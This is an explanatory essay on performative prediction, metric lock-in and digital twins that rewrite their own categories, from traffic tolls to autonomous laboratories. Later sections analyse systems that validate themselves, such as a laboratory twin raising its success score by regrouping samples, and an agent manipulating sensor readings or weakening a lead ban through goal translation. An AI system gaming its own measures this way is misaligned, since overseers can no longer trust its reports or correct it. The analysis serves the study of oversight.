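A city whose traffic systems keep interfering with one another could put a single system in charge. On the six-stage path, this is the move from Symbiotic to Governor (⟨D, T, A⟩ → ⟨I, C, A⟩). One software agent again makes the decisions, and coupling changes from tight to constitutive, so the system helps define what it manages. In Burr and colleagues' example, a street becomes a "throughput optimisation zone", and the city judges it by how many vehicles pass through.

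The danger is performative lock-in, where a system looks best by its own measures. A Governor built for throughput makes the city excellent at throughput, and anyone who wants more room for walking has to argue against the city's own figures. Burr and colleagues also give the example of a flood model, which needs no software agent. If a city models flood risk but not heat, building permits, insurance and investment all follow the flood map. The city looks well prepared by the only measure it has, while the danger from heat gets little attention.

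They support the argument with the mathematics of performative prediction, which shows that a model can look best on data it helped to produce. But that result fits the Governor less well than they suggest.

### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce a general theory of such forecasts. As early as 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that publishing an economic forecast would invalidate it, because people would act on it. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied that a published forecast can still come true if outcomes respond to it without sudden jumps. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023)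 recounts this history.

In the modern theory, θ stands for a model's settings. The distribution map D(θ) gives the data that appear once people use the model with those settings. Write Risk(θ, D(φ)) for the average error, or loss, of model θ on the data that model φ produces. The performative risk is a model's loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

Two kinds of model then deserve a name:

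- A **performatively stable** model θₛ has the lowest Risk(θ, D(θₛ)) of any θ. The data stay as θₛ made them, and no other model fits them better.
- A **performative optimum** θₒ has the lowest Risk(θ, D(θ)) of any θ. Each candidate gets the data that it would itself produce.

Most organisations deal with changing data by retraining. They collect data under the current model θₜ, find the best fit and put that into use as θₜ₊₁:

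θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest Risk(θ, D(θₜ))

A stable model is one that this procedure leaves unchanged.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with two kinds of biased coin, plus and minus. Without a forecast, a plus coin lands heads with probability 0.5 + μ and a minus coin with probability 0.5 − μ. The model forecasts 0.5 + θ for plus coins and 0.5 − θ for minus coins, and these forecasts push the true probabilities further in the same directions. A plus coin's probability of heads becomes 0.5 + μ + εθ, where ε is the strength of the performative effect. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0.

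Let μ and ε both be 0.2. Ordinary learning on data from before anyone used a forecast gives θ = μ = 0.20. Each retraining then gives θₜ₊₁ = 0.2 + 0.2θₜ.

| Model | θ | Forecast of heads, plus coin | Actual frequency of heads | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| First retraining | 0.24 | 74% | 74.8% | 0.1886 |
| Second retraining | 0.248 | 74.8% | 74.96% | 0.1877 |
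| Stable point, μ/(1 − ε) | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimum, μ/(1 − 2ε) | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The forecasts are exactly right at the stable point and wrong by almost seven percentage points at the optimum, yet the loss is lower at the optimum. The exaggerated forecast pushes the coins further from fifty-fifty, which makes them easier to predict. This lowers the loss by more than the forecast error raises it.

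Retraining works smoothly here because the distance to the stable point shrinks by four-fifths each time. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

ε measures how far the data move when the model's settings change. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best model, and β measures how strongly a change in the data can shift the slope of the loss. For the coins, γ and β are equal, so the limit is 1 and an ε of 0.2 is well below it. Above the limit, retraining can fail to settle. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is always 0 when the model predicts at least a half and always 1 when it predicts less. This jump is too abrupt for any finite ε, and retraining alternates forever between predicting 0 and predicting 1, with each prediction wrong.

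However, convergence does not guarantee a good result. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a case in which the stable point is the worst model available. With γ and β both set to 1 and ε to 0.8, the performative risk is −0.3θ², which is highest when θ is zero. Retraining from 0.5 moves θ to 0.4, then 0.32, and so on towards zero. Each new model fits the latest data better than the one before but makes the actual result worse. This can happen whenever ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, where retraining reliably converges.

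### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways for a model to reduce its loss. It can learn, which means fitting the present data better, or steer, which means changing the data to make it easier to fit.

Moving the coin model from the stable point to the optimum involves both learning and steering, which change its loss in opposite directions. On data collected at the stable point, the optimum has a loss of 0.1944, worse than the stable model's 0.1875, so an engineer who tested it on existing records would reject it. Once people use the optimum, the coins change and its loss falls to 0.1833. The move therefore raises the loss by 0.0069 through learning and lowers it by 0.0111 through steering.

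If the engineers deployed the optimal θ and then retrained the model as usual, θ would fall to 0.267 and continue back towards 0.25. To stay at the optimum, they would have to disregard the value that best fits the latest data.

Whether steering does any good depends on what the outcomes represent. Suppose plus coins are high-risk borrowers and heads means default. The optimum raises their default rate from 75 to 76.7 per cent, and the bank's forecasting score improves because more of its customers default. This can happen without anyone at the bank wanting it, if the software minimises performative risk without penalising defaults.

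Hospitals face a version of the same problem. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes models that estimate a patient's chance of dying. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies and the forecast appears correct. The hospital never learns how many of those patients would have survived with treatment. A model that predicts hospital readmission can have the opposite effect, because a high-risk forecast prompts follow-up care that keeps the patient out of hospital, so effective care makes the model look less accurate.

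### The traffic curve and its lowest point

Burr and colleagues apply the theory to a toy model of navigation, in which θ is how aggressively an app reroutes drivers, from 0 (everyone keeps to their usual route) to 1. More rerouting lowers the average travel time but makes travel times less predictable. They combine the two into a social cost, which follows a U-shaped curve, lowest at about θ = 0.3. They call that point performatively stable.

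By the definitions above, 0.3 is the performative optimum, because it is the lowest point on a curve that gives each setting's cost on the traffic that setting produces. To test whether 0.3 is stable, we would hold traffic as it is at 0.3 and check whether another setting would have a lower cost. In the toy model, cost depends only on the resulting travel times, so if those stay fixed, every setting has the same cost. Every setting therefore counts as stable, and stability doesn't distinguish 0.3 from the others. The two ideas are easy to confuse because "minimises cost on the distribution it induces" can describe either.

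A simpler road network, with invented figures, shows the difference between the two. A motorway always takes 30 minutes. A back road takes 15 minutes when empty, plus 25 minutes times the share of drivers on it. Let θ be the share of drivers the app sends by the back road.

| θ | Back road | Motorway | Average | What the latest data recommend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 min | 30 min | 30 min | Send more by the back road |
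| 0.3 (optimum) | 22.5 min | 30 min | 27.75 min | Send more by the back road |
| 0.6 (stable) | 30 min | 30 min | 30 min | No change |
| 1 | 40 min | 30 min | 40 min | Send fewer by the back road |

An app that gradually shifts drivers to whichever road was faster yesterday ends up at 0.6, where it saves nobody any time. This doesn't show up in its data, because both roads take 30 minutes and no driver could do better by switching. An app that minimised average travel time would stop at 0.3.

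Burr and colleagues write the Governor's objective as minimising Risk(θ, D(θ)), which again gives the optimum, but they explain the Governor's lock-in by performative stability. A Governor that achieved its stated objective would choose 0.3 and would not get stuck at 0.6. A system gets stuck there by retraining on its own data, which an Adaptive Monitor or an Active Steering system can also do. This kind of lock-in could therefore appear as early as the Adaptive Monitor, three stages before the Governor.

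It is also the easier kind to fix. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that one can confirm that a model is stable from its own data, but confirming that it is optimal requires knowing how other models would perform on the data they would produce. A city that suspects its app is stuck can try other settings for a few weeks and compare the results. People keep control of such a system only if somebody has the authority to run trials even when the system's own figures predict worse results.

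The problem with the Governor is that its objective counts only travel time. Suppose each car on the back road causes residents there a nuisance equal to six minutes of travel time. If the objective included that nuisance, the best share of traffic for the back road would fall from 0.30 to 0.18. The Governor will instead stay at 0.30, and trying other settings will confirm its choice, because 0.18 gives longer travel times. People can fix this by changing the measure, and the mathematics allows it because the designers supply the loss function. The theorems don't describe a system that creates its own measures, so that part of the lock-in argument needs evidence from actual institutions.

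The basic theory also includes nothing that would keep a city at the stable point. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that in this theory the world reacts to each model as if it were the first, so a city could switch to the optimum tomorrow and get the full benefit at once. Real cities have habits and infrastructure that make switching harder, and only the history-dependent versions of the theory begin to represent them.

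### Singapore's road pricing

Burr and colleagues describe four levels at which lock-in takes hold:

- **Technical:** engineers build signals and sensor networks around the system's categories.
- **Cognitive:** people learn to think in its terms, such as "traffic flow scores".
- **Material:** the city lays out its roads and parking to suit the system's targets.
- **Social:** other ideas about transport drop out of public discussion.

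Singapore's road pricing, the paper's closest real example of a traffic Governor, shows some technical lock-in, but the evidence for the other three levels is thinner.

By mid-2026, more than 96 per cent of Singapore-registered vehicles had the new satellite-based unit, according to LTA. In November 2026, CNA's *ERP gantries come down as Singapore prepares for satellite-based charging* (2026) reported that the old toll gantries were already being removed, so returning to them would mean rebuilding them.

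The new equipment nevertheless makes the scheme more flexible. Officials can add charging points without building anything and can split a charge into smaller amounts across several places, according to The Online Citizen's *Singapore trials road signs and markings for gantry-free ERP system* (2026). The government promised to add points only where congestion persists, and it has postponed charging by distance while it studies the idea. Singapore is thus becoming more committed to road pricing but freer to change the prices. Even the old hardware did not oblige officials to charge. Only 22 of 95 gantries were operational, according to a count that DollarsAndSense, a personal-finance site, attributes to LTA.

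The prices move in both directions. LTA's *Revised ERP Rates from 24 November 2025* (2025) announced lower tolls at six locations during 14 time periods for the school holidays, and a one-dollar rise at four locations during nine periods. LTA's *Revised ERP Rates from 2 June 2026* (2026) announced discounts in 18 periods until 28 June and one-dollar rises from 29 June. The discounts expired with the holidays, but the rises had no end date. The longest reduction was in Orchard, where drivers paid nothing for more than six years. That counts against social lock-in, at least in its strong form, because officials could evidently imagine a busy shopping district without a toll.

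The standard behind the prices has changed less. LTA raises tolls where traffic falls below its optimal speed, which is 45 to 65 kilometres per hour on expressways. The reviews behind these changes all assess whether traffic meets the standard, not whether speed is the right thing to measure. A street could meet the standard and still be unpleasant to cross on foot. Adjusting tolls every quarter does not rule out performative lock-in, which in Singapore would most likely lie in the continued use of speed as the measure.

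But a standard can last because people agree with it. To show cognitive or social lock-in, researchers would need to find that planners or residents had stopped considering other aims, or that proposals failed because nobody could express them as speeds. To show material lock-in, they would need evidence that Singapore had built roads or car parks differently because of the toll system. Burr and colleagues provide neither, so Singapore is better evidence that officials steered deliberately than that the system shut out alternatives.

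### Scores at work

The other existing practice that Burr and colleagues connect with the Governor is algorithmic management of workers. They argue that it not only measures performance but also turns workers into a particular kind of measurable thing. They give no figures for how many employers this describes or for what happens when an employer abandons the practice. The idea is still worth examining because a workplace can contain both kinds of lock-in.

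In a hypothetical warehouse, Ana and Ben are equally good pickers who each collect 100 items an hour from average shelves. In the first week, Ana collects slightly more by luck. The software ranks her first and sends her to the nearer shelves and Ben to the farther ones, so she now collects 104 an hour and he collects 96. The new data confirm the ranking. If Ben had been lucky instead, the data would have confirmed the opposite ranking equally well, so either ranking is stable once established, and chance determines which one it is. The manager could discover the mistake by swapping their shelves for a day, but retraining the software only on its own records would never reveal it.

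Now suppose that Ben also helps new colleagues and notices damaged goods. The score leaves this out, so swapping the shelves won't reveal it. Here the four levels are easy to picture:

| Level | In the imagined warehouse | What would show that it is real |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Scanners record items and nothing else | The employer cannot assess other work without new equipment |
| Cognitive | Managers think of a good worker as a fast one | Managers rate helpful workers no higher when the score is hidden |
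| Material | Shelves and shifts suit the fastest picking routes | Another way of working would require a new layout |
| Social | Pay talks deal only with the target rate | Workers cannot get other contributions onto the agenda |

These tests matter because an employer that scores its workers may still be free to stop. If the warehouse's managers can switch off the score and judge workers sensibly the next day, the warehouse is not locked into using it.

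Some evidence from social media suggests that cognitive effects can outlast the software that caused them. *Platform-Induced Coordination* (2026) cites a 2023 field experiment in which X's feed algorithm made users' political opinions more conservative, and the effect persisted after the algorithm stopped running. The experiment tested a feed's effect on opinions, not a digital twin's effect on work habits, so it only makes it plausible that some of a scoring system's influence would remain after the system is switched off.

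Workers can also steer in the other direction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a theorem about groups who coordinate the data they give to a learning system. Suppose 1 per cent of participants add a rare signal to their records, one that appears in only one of every 10,000 ordinary records, and pair it with the result they want the system to predict. If the system learns perfectly from what it receives, it will give that result to at least

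1 − (0.99/0.01) × 0.0001 = 99 per cent

of records carrying the signal. The theorem suits gig workers who enter their own information better than warehouse staff whose scanners record everything. An employer who noticed could also filter the signal out. Still, being measured by a system does not always leave people powerless over it.

### Measuring the power to steer

Lock-in is hard to observe before it has happened, but steering can be measured early. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a quantity called performative power, which is how much a firm could change its participants' data by its own actions. For each action f open to the firm, compare every participant's data z with what the data would be if the firm took that action, z_f. Then average the difference over all participants and take the action with the largest result:

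P = max over f of the average of E[dist(z, z_f)]

Here dist is any suitable measure of difference, such as the change in the chance that someone clicks a link, and E is the expected value.

For the coins, we can measure the difference as the change in the chance of heads. If the firm starts at the stable point and can choose any θ from 0 to 1, its most drastic choice is θ = 1, which shifts each coin's chance of heads by 0.2 × 0.75, or 15 percentage points. Moving to the optimum shifts it by only 1.7 points. A firm can therefore have much more power to steer than it currently has reason to use.

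An example from competition law gives a sense of real magnitudes. Online experiments found that a search engine can reduce traffic to its top result by as much as 66 per cent by consistently ranking it lower. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner then suppose that a shopping site gets 80 per cent of its search referrals from Google, that 70 per cent of these come while it ranks first or second, and that the effect is a fifth smaller in second place. They apply the smaller effect throughout to be cautious:

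0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 0.30

Google could therefore influence about 30 per cent of that traffic. Only the 66 per cent figure comes from the experiments, so this is a worked example, not a finding about any particular site.

Performative power, P, also limits how much a firm can gain by steering. Under suitable conditions, the performative risk of an ordinary learned model exceeds the optimum by at most a constant times P, so a firm with no performative power gains nothing from steering that it couldn't get from learning. In a simple economic model, power is greatest for a monopoly and disappears when two firms offer interchangeable services. This matters here because a city that replaces several traffic systems with one Governor also removes the competition that limited each of them.

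The bound also suggests a practical control. A city that cannot follow its Governor's reasoning can still restrict the Governor's actions, for instance by allowing tolls to change by no more than a dollar per review. That would limit how far the system could steer traffic between reviews.

Singapore had a good opportunity to measure such power when Orchard's toll returned on 7 September 2026 at 11 locations. If 80 of every 1,000 drivers changed their route, travel time or means of transport because of the one-dollar toll, the authority's performative power over those choices would be at least 8 per cent, since a higher toll might move more people. Measuring this share would require charging in some randomly chosen weeks and not in others, because average speeds also change for reasons unrelated to the toll. The result would show how strongly the toll steers drivers, but not whether they want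 to go where it steers them.

### Tight coupling plus habit?

A sceptic could object that constitutive coupling is nothing new. On this view, a Governor is a tightly coupled system that people have organised their lives around, and "constitutive" is an inflated term for institutional habit.

Much of this objection is right. Singapore's tolls apply per "passenger car unit", a standard measure that converts larger vehicles into an equivalent number of cars. The unit closely resembles the "mobility units" in Burr and colleagues' imagined city, but traffic engineers created it and a government gives it legal force. Schools and credit agencies also sort people into categories that affect their lives, and did so before anyone connected a digital twin. The philosopher Ian Hacking described a looping effect in which classifying people changes them, which then changes the classification. Hardt and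 Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that their mathematics does not capture this effect.

Burr and colleagues' flood example suggests that the third level of coupling does not depend on the second. A city could update its flood map once a year, which is loose coupling, and still use the map to determine where people may build and what insurance costs. The map becomes more constitutive when more rules and decisions depend on it, not when its data are updated more often. The step from loose to tight coupling concerns the flow of data, while the step from tight to constitutive coupling concerns institutions, so the two steps do not belong on one scale.

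Even if the objection is right, something important has changed. Money also depends on institutional habit, yet people still have to pay their debts. A driver whose toll depends on a system's categories, or a worker whose pay depends on them, has lost something that a better off switch would not restore. If the caster's twin failed for a month, the plant could measure the steel another way, because the level in the mould exists whatever the model does. But if a warehouse's scoring system failed and its contracts set pay by the score, nobody could say what the workers were owed until someone wrote a new rule.

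This gives a usable test for the threshold that Burr and colleagues leave vague. Before expanding a system, its owners can list the decisions nobody could make without it. A long list means the organisation has given the system's categories an authority that engineers cannot remove by disconnecting it. People would regain control by changing contracts, laws or budgets, and they could start before the system fails.

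### Could lock-in be good steering?

Burr and colleagues concede that lock-in might be optimal steering, but this depends on having rich measures that can change. If a city measured travel time, air quality, safety and noise, and added new concerns as they arose, it might keep the same system for decades because the system served people well.

Fybish and Susnjak describe two attitudes to performative models. The appraisal view is that a model's influence may be valuable, and the mitigation view is that it should be counteracted. They report that the philosopher Donal Khosrowi finds both unsatisfactory, because the first can let values shape a model in ways that damage its credibility and the second can throw away real benefits. The coin example illustrates both problems. The optimum lowers the loss, but only with a forecast of 83.3 per cent for something that happens 76.7 per cent of the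 time. A public authority that steered in this way would mislead the people who relied on its forecasts.

A city can avoid that conflict by publishing its forecast and its target separately. Singapore already does something close to this. It openly presents the toll as a price and the desired speed as a standard, so drivers can object to either without having to dispute a prediction.

Rich measures are not enough, because somebody still has to decide how much a minute's delay matters compared with a quieter street, and traffic data cannot settle that. If the system sets the weights, it can raise its score by giving more weight to whatever it already does well. If residents or their representatives set the weights, and can change them after seeing evidence that the system did not produce, the system may steer very well but is no longer locked in. The concession is therefore strongest where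 people can still revise the measures. People who have given up that power may be well served for a time, but they have no dependable way to notice when that stops.

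## Fifth step: systems that change their own categories

A Governor can adjust its parameters but not its categories. If it counts only vehicles and minutes, it can't treat a street as a place to walk until people add that category. The last transition on the six-stage path removes that limit (⟨I, C, A⟩ → ⟨D, C, R⟩). Coupling stays constitutive, but several systems share the decisions again, and they can rewrite their own categories and one another's.

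This ability could end performative lock-in, because a system that invented a category for walking might discover that the city has too little of it. It could also make lock-in worse if the system invented only categories in which it already did well. To have ontological autonomy, a system would therefore have to propose new categories, rebuild its model around them, judge whether they were an improvement, and have the authority to use them without asking anyone.

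### Four kinds of change in one laboratory

Suppose the laboratory twin that Burr and colleagues imagine, which starts by sorting materials by composition, is looking for solids that conduct lithium ions well enough for use in batteries. It could change in four ways:

| What changes | In the laboratory | What the chemists would see |
|---|---|---|
| A parameter | The twin lowers its estimate of how much extra chlorine improves conductivity | A different number in the same model |
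| An internal feature | Its neural network starts to combine heating time and cooling rate in a way that predicts conductivity | Better predictions, but no new term in the reports |
| An added category | The twin labels some samples "fast-cooled" and still records their composition | A new column that they can inspect or delete |
| The categories that define success | The twin treats each production route as a material and counts successes by route | A different list of materials and a different score |

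The first two changes fit Burr and colleagues' definition of an adaptive model, and the last two require a reconstructive model. The boundary is not sharp, since an unnamed feature can influence decisions as strongly as a named category.

Changing the categories that define success can improve the score without improving anything else. Suppose the laboratory has made 12 samples, using four routes for each of three compositions, and only one composition conducts well, whichever route produced it. Grouping the samples by composition gives a success rate of 33 per cent, but grouping them by route gives 100 per cent, because each route has produced one good sample. Switching to the second grouping raises the score without any new experiment, and the twin may then spend months refining routes that don't affect how well the material conducts.

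Now suppose one route works for every composition and the other three never work. Sorting by route gives one success in four, while sorting by composition gives three in three. In both cases the categories that explain the result score lower, so a twin that chose categories by counting successes would choose the wrong ones.

### Opaque categories and self-made tests

Burr and colleagues name two dangers of such a system. One is "opaque reasoning within an opaque ontology". Chemists may not know why an ordinary neural network recommends 700 degrees, but they know what a degree is. If a twin based its recommendation on a category with no human counterpart, even a complete explanation might not help them.

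This is hard to illustrate, because any category an author can describe is at least partly intelligible. Burr and colleagues' laboratory eventually classifies materials by their energy landscape (the possible arrangements of a material's atoms and the energy of each), which chemists can understand. For traffic, Burr and colleagues suggest that "rush hour" might become "oscillatory modes in flow attractor states", and they accept that such phrases may seem overly metaphorical.

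They call the other danger self-involved validation. The system makes the categories, designs the tests and interprets the results, so an error in the categories can carry through to its conclusions. The laboratory that counted successes by route is a simple example.

Opacity and self-involved validation can occur separately. A chess program may be impossible to understand, yet anyone can see whether it wins. A laboratory agent could write a clear report about categories that nobody else has tested. Zhu and Cai call an autonomous system verifiable only if evidence outside the model's own account can confirm its success, its compliance with policy and its important side effects. By that standard, self-involved validation is the greater threat to control, because people can stop using an opaque system that works badly, but only if they can tell that it does. Opacity still matters when harm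 appears late or in something nobody measures.

### Unfamiliar concepts in chess and Go

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. It never saw a human game, yet researchers could recover many human chess concepts from its neural network, as *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players lacked. They worked in four stages:

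1. They compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred in a position with weaker alternatives, and searched for a pattern of internal activity that was stronger in the preferred sequence.
2. They kept a pattern only if they could use examples of it to teach an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't yet know it. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
3. They removed another 27.1 per cent of the remainder because the patterns were not distinctive enough of AlphaZero's games compared with human games. Fewer than two in every hundred candidates survived both filters.
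4. They tested 13 of the concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The grandmasters solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or explanations for the concepts.

Together, the four grandmasters solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before the lesson and 47 per cent after it. Their individual scores rose from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Scores improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

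In one puzzle, AlphaZero uses a bishop to provoke a small pawn move and later gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop. By the usual count this trades nine points for six, but the pawn move has weakened the black king enough to put White ahead. Schut and colleagues could explain each move but found it harder to say what single concept this puzzle shared with others. The grandmaster who studied that concept still improved from solving none of four puzzles to solving two. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes such concepts as alien but learnable, and argues that people need new words for them.

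The study had no control group that studied other material, so part of what the grandmasters learned may have been to expect strange moves. Answers also counted as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero. Chess would allow a more independent test, such as playing out the positions against a different program.

AlphaZero learned internal features, but it did not change its ontology in the sense that matters for control. The pieces, the legal moves and the definition of winning stayed fixed. Researchers, not AlphaZero, turned some of its features into concepts that people could study.

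Another chess model shows why unfamiliar features are hard to identify. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but in deeper layers accuracy fell to 50–65 per cent. The deeper layers may contain concepts that people lack, but the lower scores don't establish this, because they show only that familiar concepts are hard to find there.

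Burr and colleagues mention AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the top professional Lee Sedol in 2016, as a precedent for systems that find solutions people haven't imagined. Human players seem to have learned from such programs. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) analysed professional games from 1980 to 2026 and measured "strategic tension", which is how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another. It was fairly stable until 2007, rose after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then remained high.

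The rise began before AlphaGo, so AlphaGo cannot explain all of it. The measure also relies on KataGo, another AI Go program, to estimate who will control each point on the board. Cerioli and colleagues checked the estimates against a third program, Leela Zero, but all three programs may make the same errors. Like AlphaZero, these programs play a game whose categories and winning conditions people set, and the final score provides a check because no program can change how it is calculated.

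### What autonomous laboratories have changed

A self-driving laboratory connects automated equipment to software that uses each result to choose the next experiment. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), such laboratories typically search a range of experiments, optimise one or more objectives, or learn to predict outcomes from experimental conditions. They can do all of this without changing their categories.

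*Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes a laboratory that makes powders that would spoil in air. Its AI agents worked within a human category, because the researchers had specified the class of battery material, lithium halide spinels. The laboratory examined the products with X-ray diffraction, which reveals crystal structure, and with electrical tests, and other laboratories can repeat both.

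The SynAgent system goes further because its main product is an explanation. *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (Takahara, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) describes using it to grow thin films of lithium cobalt oxide. Its agents wrote down an explanation of the process and revised it over 18 experiments. They tested conditions they predicted would fail as well as ones they predicted would work. They found that crystals formed abruptly above a certain temperature and grew best in a narrow range, from 650 to 690 °C.

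This is at most an added category, a "growth window" defined in ordinary terms as a temperature range. Another laboratory could check it by growing films inside and outside that range. Testing for failure reduces the risk of self-involved validation, though SynAgent still chose the tests and interpreted the results.

*Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents SAGA, which came closest of these systems to changing what counts as success. People give SAGA a broad goal in words. One agent proposes measurable objectives, another writes code to score them, an optimiser searches for candidates with high scores, and a fourth component looks for faults in the results. The cycle then repeats with revised objectives. Scientists can help choose the objectives, comment only on the results, or leave the whole process to the software.

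In one task, SAGA had to design very hard materials for cutting tools. It started with two measures of stiffness and, when running without human help, added measures of hardness, brittleness and stability. This changed what counted as a good material. But the new measures came from existing science, and people had set the overall goal and the range of possible designs, so SAGA changed the objectives within a human ontology.

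One good reason to let a system revise its own objectives is that a fixed definition of success can be as misleading as a changing one. In a search for antibiotics, a version with fixed objectives pushed predicted activity so high that the molecules became less suitable as drugs. The full system detected this kind of problem and added objectives to correct it.

Du and colleagues also checked the designs against measures that SAGA had no access to while it was running, and tested some designs in the laboratory. Of 28 possible antibiotics, four blocked more than 80 per cent of bacterial growth when combined with a helper compound, and one of those four showed minimal toxicity to human cells. Of 24 nanobodies, which are small antibodies, three bound to the intended target. A score that SAGA had assembled distinguished these three from the others better than any single standard measure did, but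 three successes are little evidence that the score is reliable. The researchers checked the hard materials only by computation.

SAGA's search relies on calculated scores and does not control any equipment, so it is not a digital twin. Du and colleagues see two natural next steps: adding physical experiments to the loop and letting the system formulate more of the problem. The experiments would give SAGA better evidence. But if it also chose the range of designs and judged the results, it would lose several of the limits that now keep its changes of objective easy to check.

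### When a goal loses its meaning

Changing categories creates a further problem if the system's goal depends on the old ones. Suppose an agent must keep a room at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, its goal may no longer be defined. De Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*.

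De Blanc's proposed solution is to translate each state in the new model into the states that it most resembles in the old one. If U is the value of each old state and φ gives the probability that a new state corresponds to each old state, then

value of a new state = sum of φ × U over all the old states

He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then learns that the corridor has five positions. A program searched for the translation that best preserved what the agent would see and how it would move. The table shows the program's best result, rounded, and its last row applies the same translation to a different goal.

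| New position, from the left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching old position | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, equally likely | 3 | 4 |
| Value if the goal was old position 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value if the goal was old position 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal survives, since the agent still goes to the right-hand end. The other goal is harder to translate because "third from the left" and "next to the right-hand end" were the same place in the old corridor but are different places in the new one. The translation favours the second description. The programmer may have meant either, but the old model could not express the difference.

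The same averaging could weaken a safety rule. Suppose the materials laboratory must never make a compound containing lead, and its twin starts to classify materials only by production route. If one in five samples from a route contains lead, the translated penalty for using that route is a fifth of the original. A twin that weighs penalties against benefits might then use the route, so the rule would no longer work as a ban. An infinite penalty would be too strict, because the twin would have to avoid every route that might produce a compound containing lead, even when making lead-free materials.

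De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. Another option is to define the goal by sensor readings, which keep their form when the model changes. He finds this unsatisfactory because people care about the world, and an agent may learn to manipulate the readings.

Not every change of ontology causes a crisis. People could still heat their homes to 20 degrees after physicists adopted quantum theory, because thermometers worked as before. Chemists can likewise test a sample for lead however the twin classifies it. The problem is harder when a goal is defined only by an institution's categories, as when warehouse workers' pay depends on a score.

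### The Worldbuilder and the Voyager

Comparing the Worldbuilder, ⟨E, L, R⟩, with the Voyager, ⟨I, T, R⟩, shows that new categories alone do not remove human control. The table applies both configurations to the materials laboratory.

| Part of human control | Worldbuilder | Voyager |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chemists decide whether to use the new categories and which experiments to run | The twin adopts the categories and runs experiments based on them |
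| Whether anyone can intervene in time | No experiment follows until somebody orders it | Chemists can stop the laboratory, but perhaps only after many experiments |
| Whether people understand | Chemists can study the categories before using them | Chemists have to study categories that may change again while they work |
| Whether people can go back | The old categories remain in use until chemists replace them | Going back may require new experiments as well as the old software |

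Suppose the laboratory can run 20 experiments a day and the chemists need five days to evaluate a new way of sorting materials. A Voyager would complete 100 experiments in that time. If it varied the production route each time but kept the composition the same, those experiments would reveal almost nothing about composition. The chemists could restore the old categories in a minute, but they would still lack the composition data that those five days could have produced.

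With a Worldbuilder, the chemists could test the proposal before adopting it. Another laboratory could make 30 new samples and measure their conductivity, and the chemists could compare how well composition and production route predicted the results. If production route predicted better, they could adopt it even without fully understanding why. They could test a Voyager the same way, but only if somebody set the samples aside and stopped the twin from changing its categories during the test.

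A Voyager learns directly from its experiments and could follow up a discovery overnight. Burr and colleagues argue that the mechanism that lets it validate itself also allows radical innovation. The Worldbuilder, the end point of their "controlled evolution" path, gives up some of that speed for outside checks.

The protection it offers also depends on who uses it, since the external agent may be an AI. Even a human reviewer may approve new categories as casually as many of Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands.

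Most of the precedents that Burr and colleagues cite are closer to a Worldbuilder than to a Voyager, such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold2, which revealed unfamiliar folding patterns, and software that grouped astronomical objects into new classes. These programs did not change the proteins or astronomical objects to fit their results, and scientists could compare the results with separate observations.

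### Several systems rewriting one another

In a city run as a Reconstructive Assemblage, even the boundary between the city and its twins would keep moving, and de Blanc's problem would keep recurring. Ten systems with different ontologies need 90 one-way translations to understand one another directly. Whenever one of them rewrites its categories, 18 of those translations go out of date.

Having several systems could help with self-involved validation. For example, an air-quality twin might detect harm that a traffic twin's categories no longer covered. But this check works only while the two remain independent. In an Assemblage they reshape each other, so they might agree only because they had adapted to each other.

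A city could protect itself by keeping some measures, such as road deaths and ambulance response times, that no system was allowed to rewrite. Burr and colleagues describe the Assemblage as having "no stable anchor point", and these measures would provide one. Residents could still tell whether ambulances were arriving later than before, though the measures would not help them understand the systems' other categories.

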